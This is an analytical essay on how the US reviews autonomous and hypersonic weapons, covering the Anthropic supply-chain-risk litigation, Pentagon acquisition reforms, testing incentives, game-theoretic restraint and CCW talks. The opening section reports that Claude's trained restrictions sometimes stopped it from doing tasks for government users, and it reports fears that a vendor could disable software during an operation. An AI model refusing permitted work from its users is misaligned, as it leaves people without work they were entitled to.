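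The Pentagon won in Washington on 25 September, when two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld Claude's exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They did so under a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use, and they held that motive is irrelevant. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The California court had examined one such case, where a health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

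The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, noting that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years despite its advocacy and acted only when contract talks broke down (quoted in Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside sabotage, and she read manipulation to mean deceptive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contractor's terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation.

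On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

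### Whether a company should hold a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that officials who answer to the American people, not profit-seeking corporations, should set the terms of war. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander might also have to work out in the middle of an operation which ones applied.

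After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, Pentagon officials also had a more practical worry that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company never had a veto. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government was free not to buy the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth said in February that there were many other vendors, and by May eight AI companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers backed Anthropic in court, so not all military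 opinion supported Hegseth.

Thayer's argument would be stronger if the accountable officials had an ethical review of their own. A contract for "any lawful use" leaves ethical limits to the law, and American law does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The senior review does not have to decide whether the United States should have them. Congress could set ethical limits, and it has a far better claim to do so than any company.

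Suppliers are poor substitutes for an ethics board. They have money at stake, see little of how the armed forces use their products, and can change their terms whenever they like, as Google did. But they often know more than the buyer about how their models fail, so the buyer has good reason to hear their objections before signing a contract.

The timing of a supplier's refusal also matters. The armed forces can look elsewhere if a supplier declines a use before the sale, but disabling software during an operation could get soldiers killed. In June Trump ordered agencies to ensure that nobody can disable, degrade or modify AI that the military depends on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That rule addresses the danger of a shutdown without punishing companies for stating their limits openly.

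New versions of a model may still refuse tasks that old ones performed. The Pentagon could test each version before accepting it, but Hegseth's January memo calls for the latest models within 30 days of public release. In that time, officials would depend heavily on what the supplier told them about a model's weaknesses, and suppliers now have less reason to be frank.

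## Why weapons programmes resist review

Pentagon officials, like suppliers, often have personal reasons not to look hard for a weapon's faults. Few want to field a bad weapon, but their careers, budgets and deadlines mostly reward progress, which stops when a review finds a problem. This is easiest to document in programmes for ships, tankers and headsets, because the public knows much more about them than about autonomous weapons.

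### Reviewers who answer to the sponsor

A tester whose boss wants the weapon can still report a fault, but has to think about the consequences. The boss can influence the review without threatening anyone, by deciding which tests to pay for and whose opinion to ask.

On 29 June 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth put most of the American military's smaller drones under one manager. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) covers aerial drones of up to about 600 kilograms, robot boats and ground vehicles, counter-drone weapons, and the software for autonomy and swarms. Several larger programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, stay with their existing managers, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*. The new manager directs what the services buy, sets safety standards,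 oversees operational tests and decides when a system is ready for mass production. The manager can also borrow staff from elsewhere in the department and contribute to their performance evaluations. If testers are among them, their careers will depend partly on the official whose drones they test.

Some checks remain. The Pentagon's General Counsel must approve and supervise the manager's lawyers. The manager can halt the fielding of a system, but has more reason than anyone else not to. The memo does not mention the senior review of autonomous weapons, so that review presumably continues. But three of the four officials who conduct it will sit on a board that directs and advises the manager. The fourth, the Under Secretary for Policy, has no listed seat. The deputy secretary, who can waive the review, will chair the board.

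The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026), which announced a similar post in August, says that years of fragmented authority "dispersed accountability" and slowed delivery. This is a reasonable defence of the post. If six offices approve a drone that then fails, each can blame the others, which a single manager cannot do. But having a single manager only makes it clear who is responsible after a failure. To find the fault beforehand, the manager needs staff who can report problems without risking promotion.

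### Money and jobs before the evidence

The Pentagon has to secure money years before it knows whether a weapon will work. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026), officials have an incentive to award large contracts early and spend quickly to keep the money from going to another programme. They often measure success by the amount spent. A reviewer who later raises doubts must contend with a factory, its workforce and the members of Congress who represent them.

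The Navy ordered six Constellation-class frigates, using contract options worth more than $3.4 billion, before completing their basic and functional design. In November 2025 it cut the planned class from 20 ships to two, and by the following spring it was reviewing those two as well. Navy officials told GAO that they also planned to use $2 billion to find other work for the shipyard, Fincantieri Marinette Marine, and to train and retain its workers.

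Some of that $2 billion may be well spent. Skilled welders who leave for other jobs may not come back, and the Navy will need shipyards for its next frigate. But officials could make the same argument for continuing any weapon at any stage, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular weapon is worth having.

Drone manufacturing may soon grow much larger. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up nearly 240-fold from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. If Congress provides the money and companies hire to match, reviewers will probably face pressure to approve the drones before much test data is available. The frigate shows that a government can still stop a programme late, but that doing so is expensive.

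### Production that overlaps with testing

HACM, the Air Force's hypersonic cruise missile, shows how a tight schedule can reduce testing. The Air Force has cut the number of flight tests planned for the first phase from seven to five. Officials told GAO that the schedule had effectively no slack, so one serious failure would probably leave too little time for all five. Engineers were also testing parts before they had finished the design, and might have to redesign any that failed. Even so, the Air Force planned to start a second, overlapping phase of purchases between October and December 2026, before the flights had demonstrated everything the missile is supposed to do. It wanted to build up stocks and avoid a gap in production.

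Producing a weapon before testing is finished can be sensible. Suppose pausing a production line for a year would cost $200 million, while continuing would produce 40 missiles that would each cost $10 million to rebuild if tests revealed a flaw. Continuing risks $400 million in rebuilding costs, so it is cheaper on average only if the chance of such a flaw is below 50%.

The Pentagon often takes risks on unproven technology. Of 40 programmes that entered its faster "middle tier" purchasing route between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies when they entered. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with mature technologies and reached full production within five years.

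The Army built almost 10,000 IVAS augmented-reality headsets for soldiers with little evidence from realistic tests, and ran no operational test on the second version. Soldiers found the headsets difficult to wear and no better than their existing equipment. The Army put the headsets into storage instead of issuing them, so starting production before testing is complete does not always put bad equipment into soldiers' hands. But officers might find it harder to keep 10,000 drones in storage during a war.

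The Air Force defends overlap in the case of the KC-46, a refuelling aircraft. By January 2026 it had bought 173, although it still needs to replace the refuelling boom and the camera system that guides it. The programme office argues that accepting aircraft while fixing their faults is the fastest and cheapest way to get a fully capable tanker. That may be true, since a tanker with a poor camera can still do useful work. But the argument doesn't apply to an autonomous weapon that often attacks the wrong target, because attacking the right target is its main function.

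Delays can also reduce the time left for testing without changing the promised delivery date. GAO's 2025 assessment found that six programmes had postponed their first usable capability by more than a year. The 2026 assessment found only two such delays, but eight other programmes had postponed tests, production decisions or other steps towards that capability without officially postponing the capability itself by as much. Testers who find a fault in the last few months may then get the blame for making the programme late.

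### Secrecy

Secrecy excludes many of the people most likely to ask awkward questions. For the most sensitive American programmes, the defence secretary can limit reports to eight of the 535 members of Congress: the chair and the senior opposition member of each of four committees.

Secrecy rules limited the number of officials who could examine the costs of the Navy's A-12 stealth bomber. In April 1990 Defence Secretary Dick Cheney gave Congress a favourable account of the programme. By June the manufacturers had admitted that they could not deliver the aircraft on time or for the agreed price. Cheney cancelled the programme in January 1991, before the aircraft had flown. Managers had contributed to the failure by passing on optimistic estimates despite warnings, and secrecy left fewer people in a position to challenge those estimates.

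The new drone manager can classify information about the drones and leads the Pentagon's discussions with Congress about them. Other officials must coordinate with the manager before they talk to Congress about the drones. The person with the most to lose from a drone's failure therefore has considerable control over who hears about it. Classifying a programme can also remove it from the best public audit, GAO's annual assessment, which omits classified programmes even though they account for a substantial part of military spending.

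Some of this secrecy is justified because an enemy who learned a drone's weaknesses could exploit them. That is a reason to keep detailed test results from the public, but not from reviewers with security clearances. The Pentagon could also publish how many weapons it has reviewed and how many it has rejected without helping an enemy much.

### Exceptions that become routine

When an armed force creates a fast route for special cases, managers notice that it has fewer steps. As more programmes take it, those on the ordinary route start to look slow. The US Congress created one such route, the middle tier, in 2015 for prototypes and proven designs that could be ready within five years. According to GAO's 2026 assessment, the 23 largest middle-tier programmes were together due to cost at least $49 billion, and seven programmes big enough to count as major had recently joined the tier.

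The Army's IFPC air-defence launcher was due to move to the ordinary route when production began in early 2025. That April the Army put it on another fast route instead, partly to get launchers to American forces in South Korea sooner. The Pentagon's test office had already raised concerns about the programme. The Army had used a computer model for a purpose it wasn't accredited for, and had changed one assessment in ways that might have made the conditions unrealistic. By November the Army was seeking accreditation for the model and had restored the original conditions. Testers could therefore still influence a programme on a fast route.

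The military had good reason to hurry, because a launcher still in development could not protect anyone in Korea. But North Korea has threatened American forces for more than 70 years, so the same argument could justify an exception in any year. Unless an exception expires, officials have little reason to complete the steps they skipped. The waiver in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons has the same weakness because it has no time limit.

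### Software that changes between decisions

A weapon's software can change every month, but formal decisions about the weapon come years apart. A programming error in the Patriot air-defence system, separate from the misidentifications of 2003, shows that both hasty and slow updates can be dangerous.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, and the computer's version was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the total error was

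3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Programmers had improved the time conversion in some parts of the Patriot's software but not in others, so the errors no longer cancelled out. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and its timing was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. The Army had released corrected software nine days before the attack, but it reached Dhahran the day after.

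An incomplete update had contributed to the fault, and the soldiers remained exposed to it because a later update was delayed. Fully reviewing every update would have prolonged that delay, but a 100-hour test of the system could have revealed the drift before the war.

The Pentagon's answer is to keep testing throughout a weapon's life. The Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026) describes its AI strategy as embracing "continuous test and evaluation". This suits software better than a review every few years, provided that somebody tests each version and has the authority to block a bad one. But the Pentagon has yet to show that it can do this with fewer testers after the cuts to the operational test office.

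### Blame for delay and blame for harm

A late weapon embarrasses its manager immediately, but harm from a badly tested one may come years later. Suppose a six-month test would certainly bring a manager one unit of blame for lateness, while skipping it would leave a 10% chance of a disaster that would bring 50 units. A manager who expected to answer for the disaster would face an average of five units of blame for skipping the test, and so would run it. But if there is only a one in ten chance that anyone would trace the disaster back to that manager, the expected blame falls to half a unit and skipping the test looks better, even though the danger to soldiers and civilians is the same.

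Long programmes make this worse. Major American weapons now take more than 12 years on average to reach a first usable capability, so the official who takes an early shortcut has often moved on before anyone uses the weapon.

Recent Pentagon orders make officials more likely to be blamed for delay. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, Hegseth's November 2025 order makes speed the "organizing principle" of weapons buying, rewards timely delivery and penalises delay. The Department of War's AI strategy asks officials to rank projects by speed and impact, and to measure "deployment velocity" for the leading ones. It also asks them to measure usage and effect on missions, but not to count mistakes.

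An order of 5 November 2026 on counter-drone weapons requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use them as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Officials must report each case to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Vincent mentions no similar requirement to record the risks of approving a request.

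There is a good argument for recording delays. If a base has no defence against drones because an official was slow to process a form, the people on the base bear the risk and the official may never hear about it. A written record makes that risk visible. Requiring officials to also record the risks they accept when they approve a weapon would be fairer and more useful to reviewers.

### What the Pentagon reorganised, and which checks survived

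From November 2025 the Pentagon reorganised much of its weapons buying for speed. The changes moved more checks than they abolished.

| Change | Removed | Kept | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition reform, November 2025 | The joint process for setting requirements | Testing, adjusted to each programme | Choices about money and requirements, to portfolio executives |
| Single drone manager, June 2026 | No check outright | General Counsel's supervision of the lawyers | Safety standards, oversight of tests and approval of mass production, to the manager |
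| Counter-drone memos, September and November 2026 | A sentence on coordinating a fielding review | Legal review | The route by which legal reviews reach the General Counsel |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, planned for October 2027 | None announced | Congress's power over new commands | Possibly some buying powers, to the command |

The joint requirements process was slow, but it let officials outside a service ask whether the military needed a weapon before anyone had spent much on it. The Pentagon's acquisition strategy also calls for replacing the "analysis of alternatives", a study that compares a proposed weapon with other ways of doing the job. A strategic reviewer could have used that study to ask whether a ballistic missile could do the work of a hypersonic glider. The strategy does propose one new check, using plans for maturing technology to oversee middle-tier programmes.

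GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, a separate report published on 3 December 2026, found that weaknesses in the traditional acquisition policies had contributed to the Pentagon spending billions of dollars on equipment that did not consistently meet soldiers' needs. It mainly criticises the services' new plans for giving portfolio managers too little freedom. It also notes that the Pentagon's central offices intend to concentrate on broad issues instead of overseeing individual systems. That may speed up acquisition, but it leaves fewer people outside the services examining any one weapon.

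The new portfolio executives each run a group of related programmes. *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (Crowell & Moring) says they have authority over a team that includes testing experts, and can move money and trade one requirement for another. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the House's defence bill would let them shift up to 10% of their research, development and testing budget into buying weapons. This could help a successful prototype reach soldiers, but it would also let an executive who is short of money for production take some from testing.

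The first counter-drone memo, dated 28 September, contained some sensible ways to save time. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force will keep shared hazard assessments and a list of approved safety measures, which should save each reviewer from starting from scratch. The Pentagon also wants to reduce the time it takes to approve already tested systems for connection to its networks from months to days or weeks.

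Under the November version, completed legal reviews go to the General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. That version also drops a sentence saying that this deputy would help coordinate a fielding review. A footnote describes the changes as removing references to the deputy's post, so they do not prove that the Pentagon has abolished the fielding review.

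The urgency has some independent support. In *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), the DoD Office of Inspector General warned in January about the protection of bases in the United States. In *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (2026), Joint Interagency Task Force 401 claims that its first six months showed "that speed and accountability can coexist". The inspector general had planned to examine how the services followed the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone weapons. But in June *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) changed the subject to whether the systems work together, so outsiders may have to wait longer for an independent check of the task force's claim.

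Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027. Vincent reports that its planners intend to consult Congress on purchasing authority by the end of 2026 and to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. The Senate must confirm that choice.

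A new unified command needs authority from Congress, but the planners wrote that if Congress passes no such law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate's defence bill would allow, but not require, such a command.

If the command gets the powers it wants, it could both buy drones and prepare forces to use them. Special Operations Command has bought some of its own equipment since the late 1980s. Combining the two roles has advantages, since people who will depend on a weapon in combat have a strong reason to want it to work. But users mostly notice whether a weapon helps them win, and have less reason to notice a risk to civilians far away or to relations with a nuclear rival. The announced milestones don't mention reviewing either risk.

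### The case for moving faster

In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, with hulls shaped to deflect the blast of a roadside bomb. Marine Corps staff set the request aside, and the Pentagon did not begin buying such vehicles in large numbers until 2007. Roadside bombs killed hundreds of American troops in the meantime. Faster procurement would have saved some of them, though nobody can say exactly how many.

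The war in Ukraine has strengthened the argument. Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge* notes that both sides have used drones to change their tactics. A radio that works one month may be useless the next because the enemy has learned to jam it, so a drone maker can't wait a year for permission to change a frequency. A weapon begun when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 would arrive in 2034 if it took the American average of 12 years.

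Some reviews also add paperwork without making anyone safer, and abolishing them would lose very little. GAO found that programmes get through early reviews on "paperwork and promises" instead of the product's performance. The arms control impact statements of the 1970s had much the same defect.

But these arguments are stronger against slow engineering than against legal, ethical or strategic review. GAO's explanations for late weapons include immature technology, faulty software and poor test results. Breaking Defense reports that the T-7 training jet is late largely because of extra engineering analysis and because aircraft were out of action for lack of spare parts and maintenance staff. GAO did not set out to measure the time taken by lawyers and senior reviewers, and no figure is publicly available. Officials who want to speed up weapons programmes by cutting those reviews should first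 show that the reviews cause the delays.

Speed and scrutiny are also easier to combine than people who make this argument suggest. Before the Pentagon placed its largest orders for mine-resistant vehicles, testers set off explosives under samples to find out which designs protected the crew. The successful companies that GAO studied reassess each product at least every six months and don't commit the largest sums until they have validated a design. Reviewing often and dropping bad ideas early helps them move quickly.

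### What a law could change

Congress could remove several of these obstacles. It could have testers and legal reviewers report to someone other than the weapon's sponsor, and forbid large production contracts until specified tests are complete. It could also make exceptions expire, give cleared congressional staff access to secret test results, and require tests whenever an update changes how a weapon selects targets.

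Such laws need staff and money. The law that made the test office separate did not protect its staff in 2025. Lawmakers are also reducing some of their own oversight. According to Field, the House and Senate bills would together eliminate roughly 40 reporting requirements and repeal dozens of older provisions. Some of those reports may well be useless, but Congress should check what information it would lose with each repeal.

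Other obstacles would remain under any law. Members of Congress with a shipyard or missile factory in their district or state will still want to protect its jobs, and they would have to vote for the rule that delays its contracts. Some test results have to stay secret. Programmers can't always tell which small software changes will matter. Congress could require officials to record the risk of approving a weapon alongside the risk of delaying it, but officials would still hear complaints about a delay years before anyone discovered the harm from an approval.

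## Restraint when rivals may not reciprocate

Even if Congress removed every obstacle to review inside the Pentagon, supporters of fast fielding could still argue that if the United States holds a weapon back and China or Russia does not, American troops may have to face that weapon without one of their own. Klare quotes Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, who predicted in 2021 that the country that mastered the new technologies would have a significant and perhaps decisive advantage at the start of the next war. Officers in Beijing and Moscow can make the same argument to their own leaders, and the faster one country moves, the more convincing it sounds in the others.

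### A game with two states

Suppose two rivals, Red and Blue, each decide whether to field a new weapon. A state gets 4 if it fields the weapon alone and 0 if only its rival does. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both field it, each gets 1, because the advantages cancel out and both have paid for the weapon. A state that fields the weapon also bears an expected cost c from accidents, such as shooting down its own aircraft or starting a war by mistake. Blue's payoffs are:

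| | Red holds back | Red fields |
|---|---|---|
| Blue holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Blue fields | 4 − c | 1 − c |

If Red holds back, Blue does better by fielding the weapon when 4 − c is more than 3. If Red fields the weapon, Blue does better by fielding it too when 1 − c is more than 0. Both conditions require c to be below 1, so whatever Red does, Blue should field the weapon if c is below 1 and hold back if c is above 1. The same is true for Red.

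When c is below 1, the objection to one-sided restraint is correct. At c = 0.5, both states field the weapon and get 0.5 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Neither can do better by holding back alone, because it would then get 0. At c = 1.5, a rival's having the weapon is a bad reason to field it, because a state that copies its rival gets −0.5 and would be better off without the weapon.

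People who argue about restraint are therefore partly arguing about c, often without saying so. If an accident would mean a loss of 40 units, c is 0.8 when the chance of an accident is 2% and 1.2 when it is 3%. A review would try to estimate that chance. Testers can help by measuring, for example, how often the weapon attacks the wrong target. Strategic reviewers would have to judge how likely a mistake is to start a war, which is much less certain, so their estimate of c may often be a range that includes 1.

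Blue also gives up much less by reviewing the weapon than by never deploying it. Suppose Red has already fielded its version, the payoffs are yearly, Blue's weapon would serve for ten years, and Blue thinks c is either 0 or 3. If the weapon is safe, a one-year review deprives Blue of one unit of benefit. If the weapon is dangerous, the review prevents a loss of two units a year for ten years. The review is therefore worth holding if the chance that the weapon is dangerous is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%.

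This calculation favors the review, since it assumes that reviewers are always right and that Blue would never withdraw a weapon that kept causing accidents. If war broke out during the year of review, Blue could also lose far more than one unit from the delay. Still, a rival's refusal to wait is a much better argument against giving up a weapon than against reviewing it for a year.

### What the game leaves out

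The state that fields a weapon may not bear all the harm from its accidents. If an accident's expected harm is 1.5 but two thirds of it falls on civilians in other countries, the state counts only 0.5 and fields the weapon.

The cost, c, may also depend on what the rival does. Two automated forces can set each other off, so c might be 0.5 for a state that fields its weapons alone and 1.5 for each state if both do. Each state would then want to field its weapons only if the other held back. That rewards moving first, which discourages states from taking time over reviews.

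States also have intermediate options between fielding a weapon and giving it up. Blue could develop the software for an autonomous drone, test it and keep it ready without issuing it to units. If Blue could catch up within weeks, holding back alone would be worth more than 0. This works better for software than for hypersonic missiles, because a state whose factory makes a dozen missiles a year can't catch up quickly.

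Finally, real rivals make the choice repeatedly. Suppose both have agreed to hold back, c is 0, and each values a payoff next year at 70% of the same payoff now. A state that cheats gains one unit a year until its rival notices and fields the weapon too, then loses two units a year compared with keeping the agreement. With these numbers, cheating leaves the state worse off if the rival notices within three years, but better off if the rival takes four. An agreement can therefore survive without much trust if each side would discover a breach fairly soon.

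### Three earlier attempts

In the late 1960s the United States developed missiles that carried several nuclear warheads, each aimed at a different target. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72–6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to immediately stop deploying strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind President Nixon, and the Air Force began deploying the Minuteman III, with three warheads, in June.

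The two governments did discuss a ban that spring. The American offer required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had long refused. The Soviet offer banned production and deployment but allowed flight tests, so the Soviet Union could have caught up in testing while the Americans had no good way to check its factories. Neither side accepted the other's offer, and Soviet missiles with multiple warheads entered service in the mid-1970s.

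The American lead in multiple-warhead missiles lasted about five years, after which both sides had them. If it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, an attacker with single-warhead missiles must use two missiles to destroy one. With three warheads on each, two missiles can destroy three. The new missiles therefore weakened crisis stability. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about their consequences. In 2014 the United States finished reducing its Minuteman missiles to one warhead each, although Russia kept multiple warheads on many of its own missiles.

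States did better with blinding lasers. In October 1995 they banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A Chinese company was marketing such a laser that year, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted one that autumn. China, Russia and the United States all later joined the protocol. The protocol does not provide for inspections, but no army is known to have adopted blinding lasers as a regular weapon since.

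The third attempt began in April 2022, when the United States unilaterally pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155–9 to call on all states to make the same commitment, with Russia and China voting against. Even so, no state is publicly known to have carried out a destructive test in the three years after the American pledge.

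These cases seem to differ mainly in how much the states gave up. Armies that renounced blinding lasers could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The United States gave up only tests whose debris would endanger its own satellites. It kept interceptors that could hit a satellite, as it had shown in 2008. In the game's terms, c was above 1, so the pledge made sense whether or not Russia copied it. Multiple warheads, by contrast, let each side attack many more targets without building more missiles.

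Timing also mattered. States banned blinding lasers before any army relied on them, but American engineers had been flight-testing multiple warheads since 1968. Verification explains less of the difference than might be expected, because the laser ban has lasted without it and both superpowers could observe each other's missile tests.

States are less likely to ban weapons they want, although they did ban blinding lasers when somebody was already building and selling them. Hypersonic missiles may therefore be hard to restrict, because their owners value them highly and because, like multiple warheads, they can threaten a rival's forces. Drones that keep attacking after jamming are also too useful for states to give up easily. A ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets has better prospects, because it would still allow the Phalanx and other defences against missiles.

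### What a rival can see

A boost-glide test is hard to hide because early-warning satellites can detect the launch. The tester also has to clear ships and aircraft from a corridor that may be thousands of kilometres long. American officials knew about China's 2021 test of a glider that flew most of the way around the world, and the press reported it that October. Tests of hypersonic cruise missiles are harder to spot because an aircraft can launch the missile with a small booster, and the flight can be much shorter. Neither kind of test reveals whether the missile will carry a nuclear warhead in service.

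Satellite images reveal almost nothing about a weapon's autonomy when it depends on software. A change of settings can let the same drone attack without waiting for an operator's approval. Engineers can test much of the software indoors on recorded video, and an outdoor trial looks like any other drone flight. A state could show inspectors one version of the code and install another as soon as they left, and it would also have good reason not to show them the code at all.

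Wreckage is also poor evidence of whether a person chose the target. A drone that hit a moving truck while its radio was jammed may have selected the truck on its own, or may have followed one that an operator selected earlier. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed in 2013 that each weapon keep a tamper-proof record of the human decision behind every attack. A state could deposit a digital fingerprint of the record with an international body and reveal the record only if accused of a violation. This might clear a state that had followed the rules, but it would not reveal a secret stock of drones that kept no records.

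### Banning hypersonic tests

Flight tests of hypersonic missiles are visible, so a ban on them would need no inspectors in factories. For this reason, some analysts want to ban the tests instead of the missiles. Gubrud made the case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015, when no state had yet fielded a boost-glide weapon. Without flight tests, a state can't find out whether its glider survives the heat or hits its target, and should hesitate to rely on it in a war.

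Tong Zhao, a Chinese arms control analyst, replied that no clear technical line separates hypersonic missiles from other conventional weapons that can also threaten nuclear forces. A ban on gliders might push states towards ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads. Negotiators would also have to exempt spaceplanes, which glide at hypersonic speed when they return from orbit. They could define the banned tests by flight path, but engineers would then look for useful tests that fell just outside the definition.

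Winning support for the ban would be harder now than in 2015, because the four states with gliders in service could keep them, while other countries with programmes would have to stop before they had any. It would also leave the US Army with less evidence about Dark Eagle than the Pentagon's testers want. Supporters would count this as an advantage, since a commander who doubts a missile is less likely to start a war with it. But a government that fired the missile anyway would know little about where it might land.

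More modest steps, such as notification and inspection, look easier. Russia and the United States have notified each other of long-range ballistic missile launches since a 1988 agreement, and could extend this to shorter-range gliders. Gliders can also be inspected. In November 2019 Russia showed its Avangard glider to American inspectors under the New START treaty, which limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. These steps would not slow the competition much, but could reduce the danger that one side mistakes a test for an attack.

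### Klare's framework

Klare's 2023 framework starts from the view that no single treaty could cover AI, autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles and cyberweapons. It proposes a series of steps from informal measures to binding ones:

1. Educate officials and the public about the risks.
2. Have scientists and arms control experts from rival countries meet to identify dangers and possible limits, at first unofficially and later with government experts present.
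3. Take steps alone or with like-minded states, without waiting for a formal agreement.
4. Hold talks between senior American, Chinese and Russian officials on the risk of nuclear war, along with measures to build trust.
5. Negotiate agreements between two or more states once leaders appreciate the risks.

In the game, the early steps make sense even without trust between the rivals. If c is above 1 but governments believe it is below 1, experts who persuade them of the danger change what each government wants to do in its own interest. The third step suits cases like the satellite tests, where a state benefits from its own restraint. The rivals need an agreement with some means of detecting a breach only when c is below 1.

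The framework is weaker on how to get from one step to the next. Klare suggested discussing hypersonic missiles in the American–Russian talks on strategic stability, but Washington had paused those talks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and all three powers had no established forum for discussing limits. The framework also has no deadlines, and Japan and the United States have both fielded gliders since its publication, so the process has to move faster than it has so far if it is to slow deployment. However, states could take the steps out of order, starting with whichever one a rival will accept.

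### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have come closest to the last of these steps on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts under the CCW spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to negotiate from. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that 66 of them were parties to the CCW.

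The experts dropped some content before adopting a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a machine-made transcript of the preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

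The convention's 128 parties then met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules. The Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and the legal news service Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to" such a treaty. The ICRC wanted states to draft the rules within a year.

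The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a treaty mandate, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its later procedural objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

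Russia had given its reasons in September, arguing that existing law already covers these weapons fully, that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomy could reduce the harm done in war. It wanted each state to decide how people should control the weapons. American diplomats stressed that much work remained on applying existing law, and asked for several years to do it, along with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of national practice.

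Existing law applies, as both governments say, but most states at the conference argued that it was not designed for automated targeting decisions. The legal argument probably isn't the whole explanation. States with advanced programmes have more to lose from a ban, and the ABC News report concludes that Russia and the United States want a freer hand to develop such weapons. China was more guarded, asking in September only for a mandate that all sides could accept.

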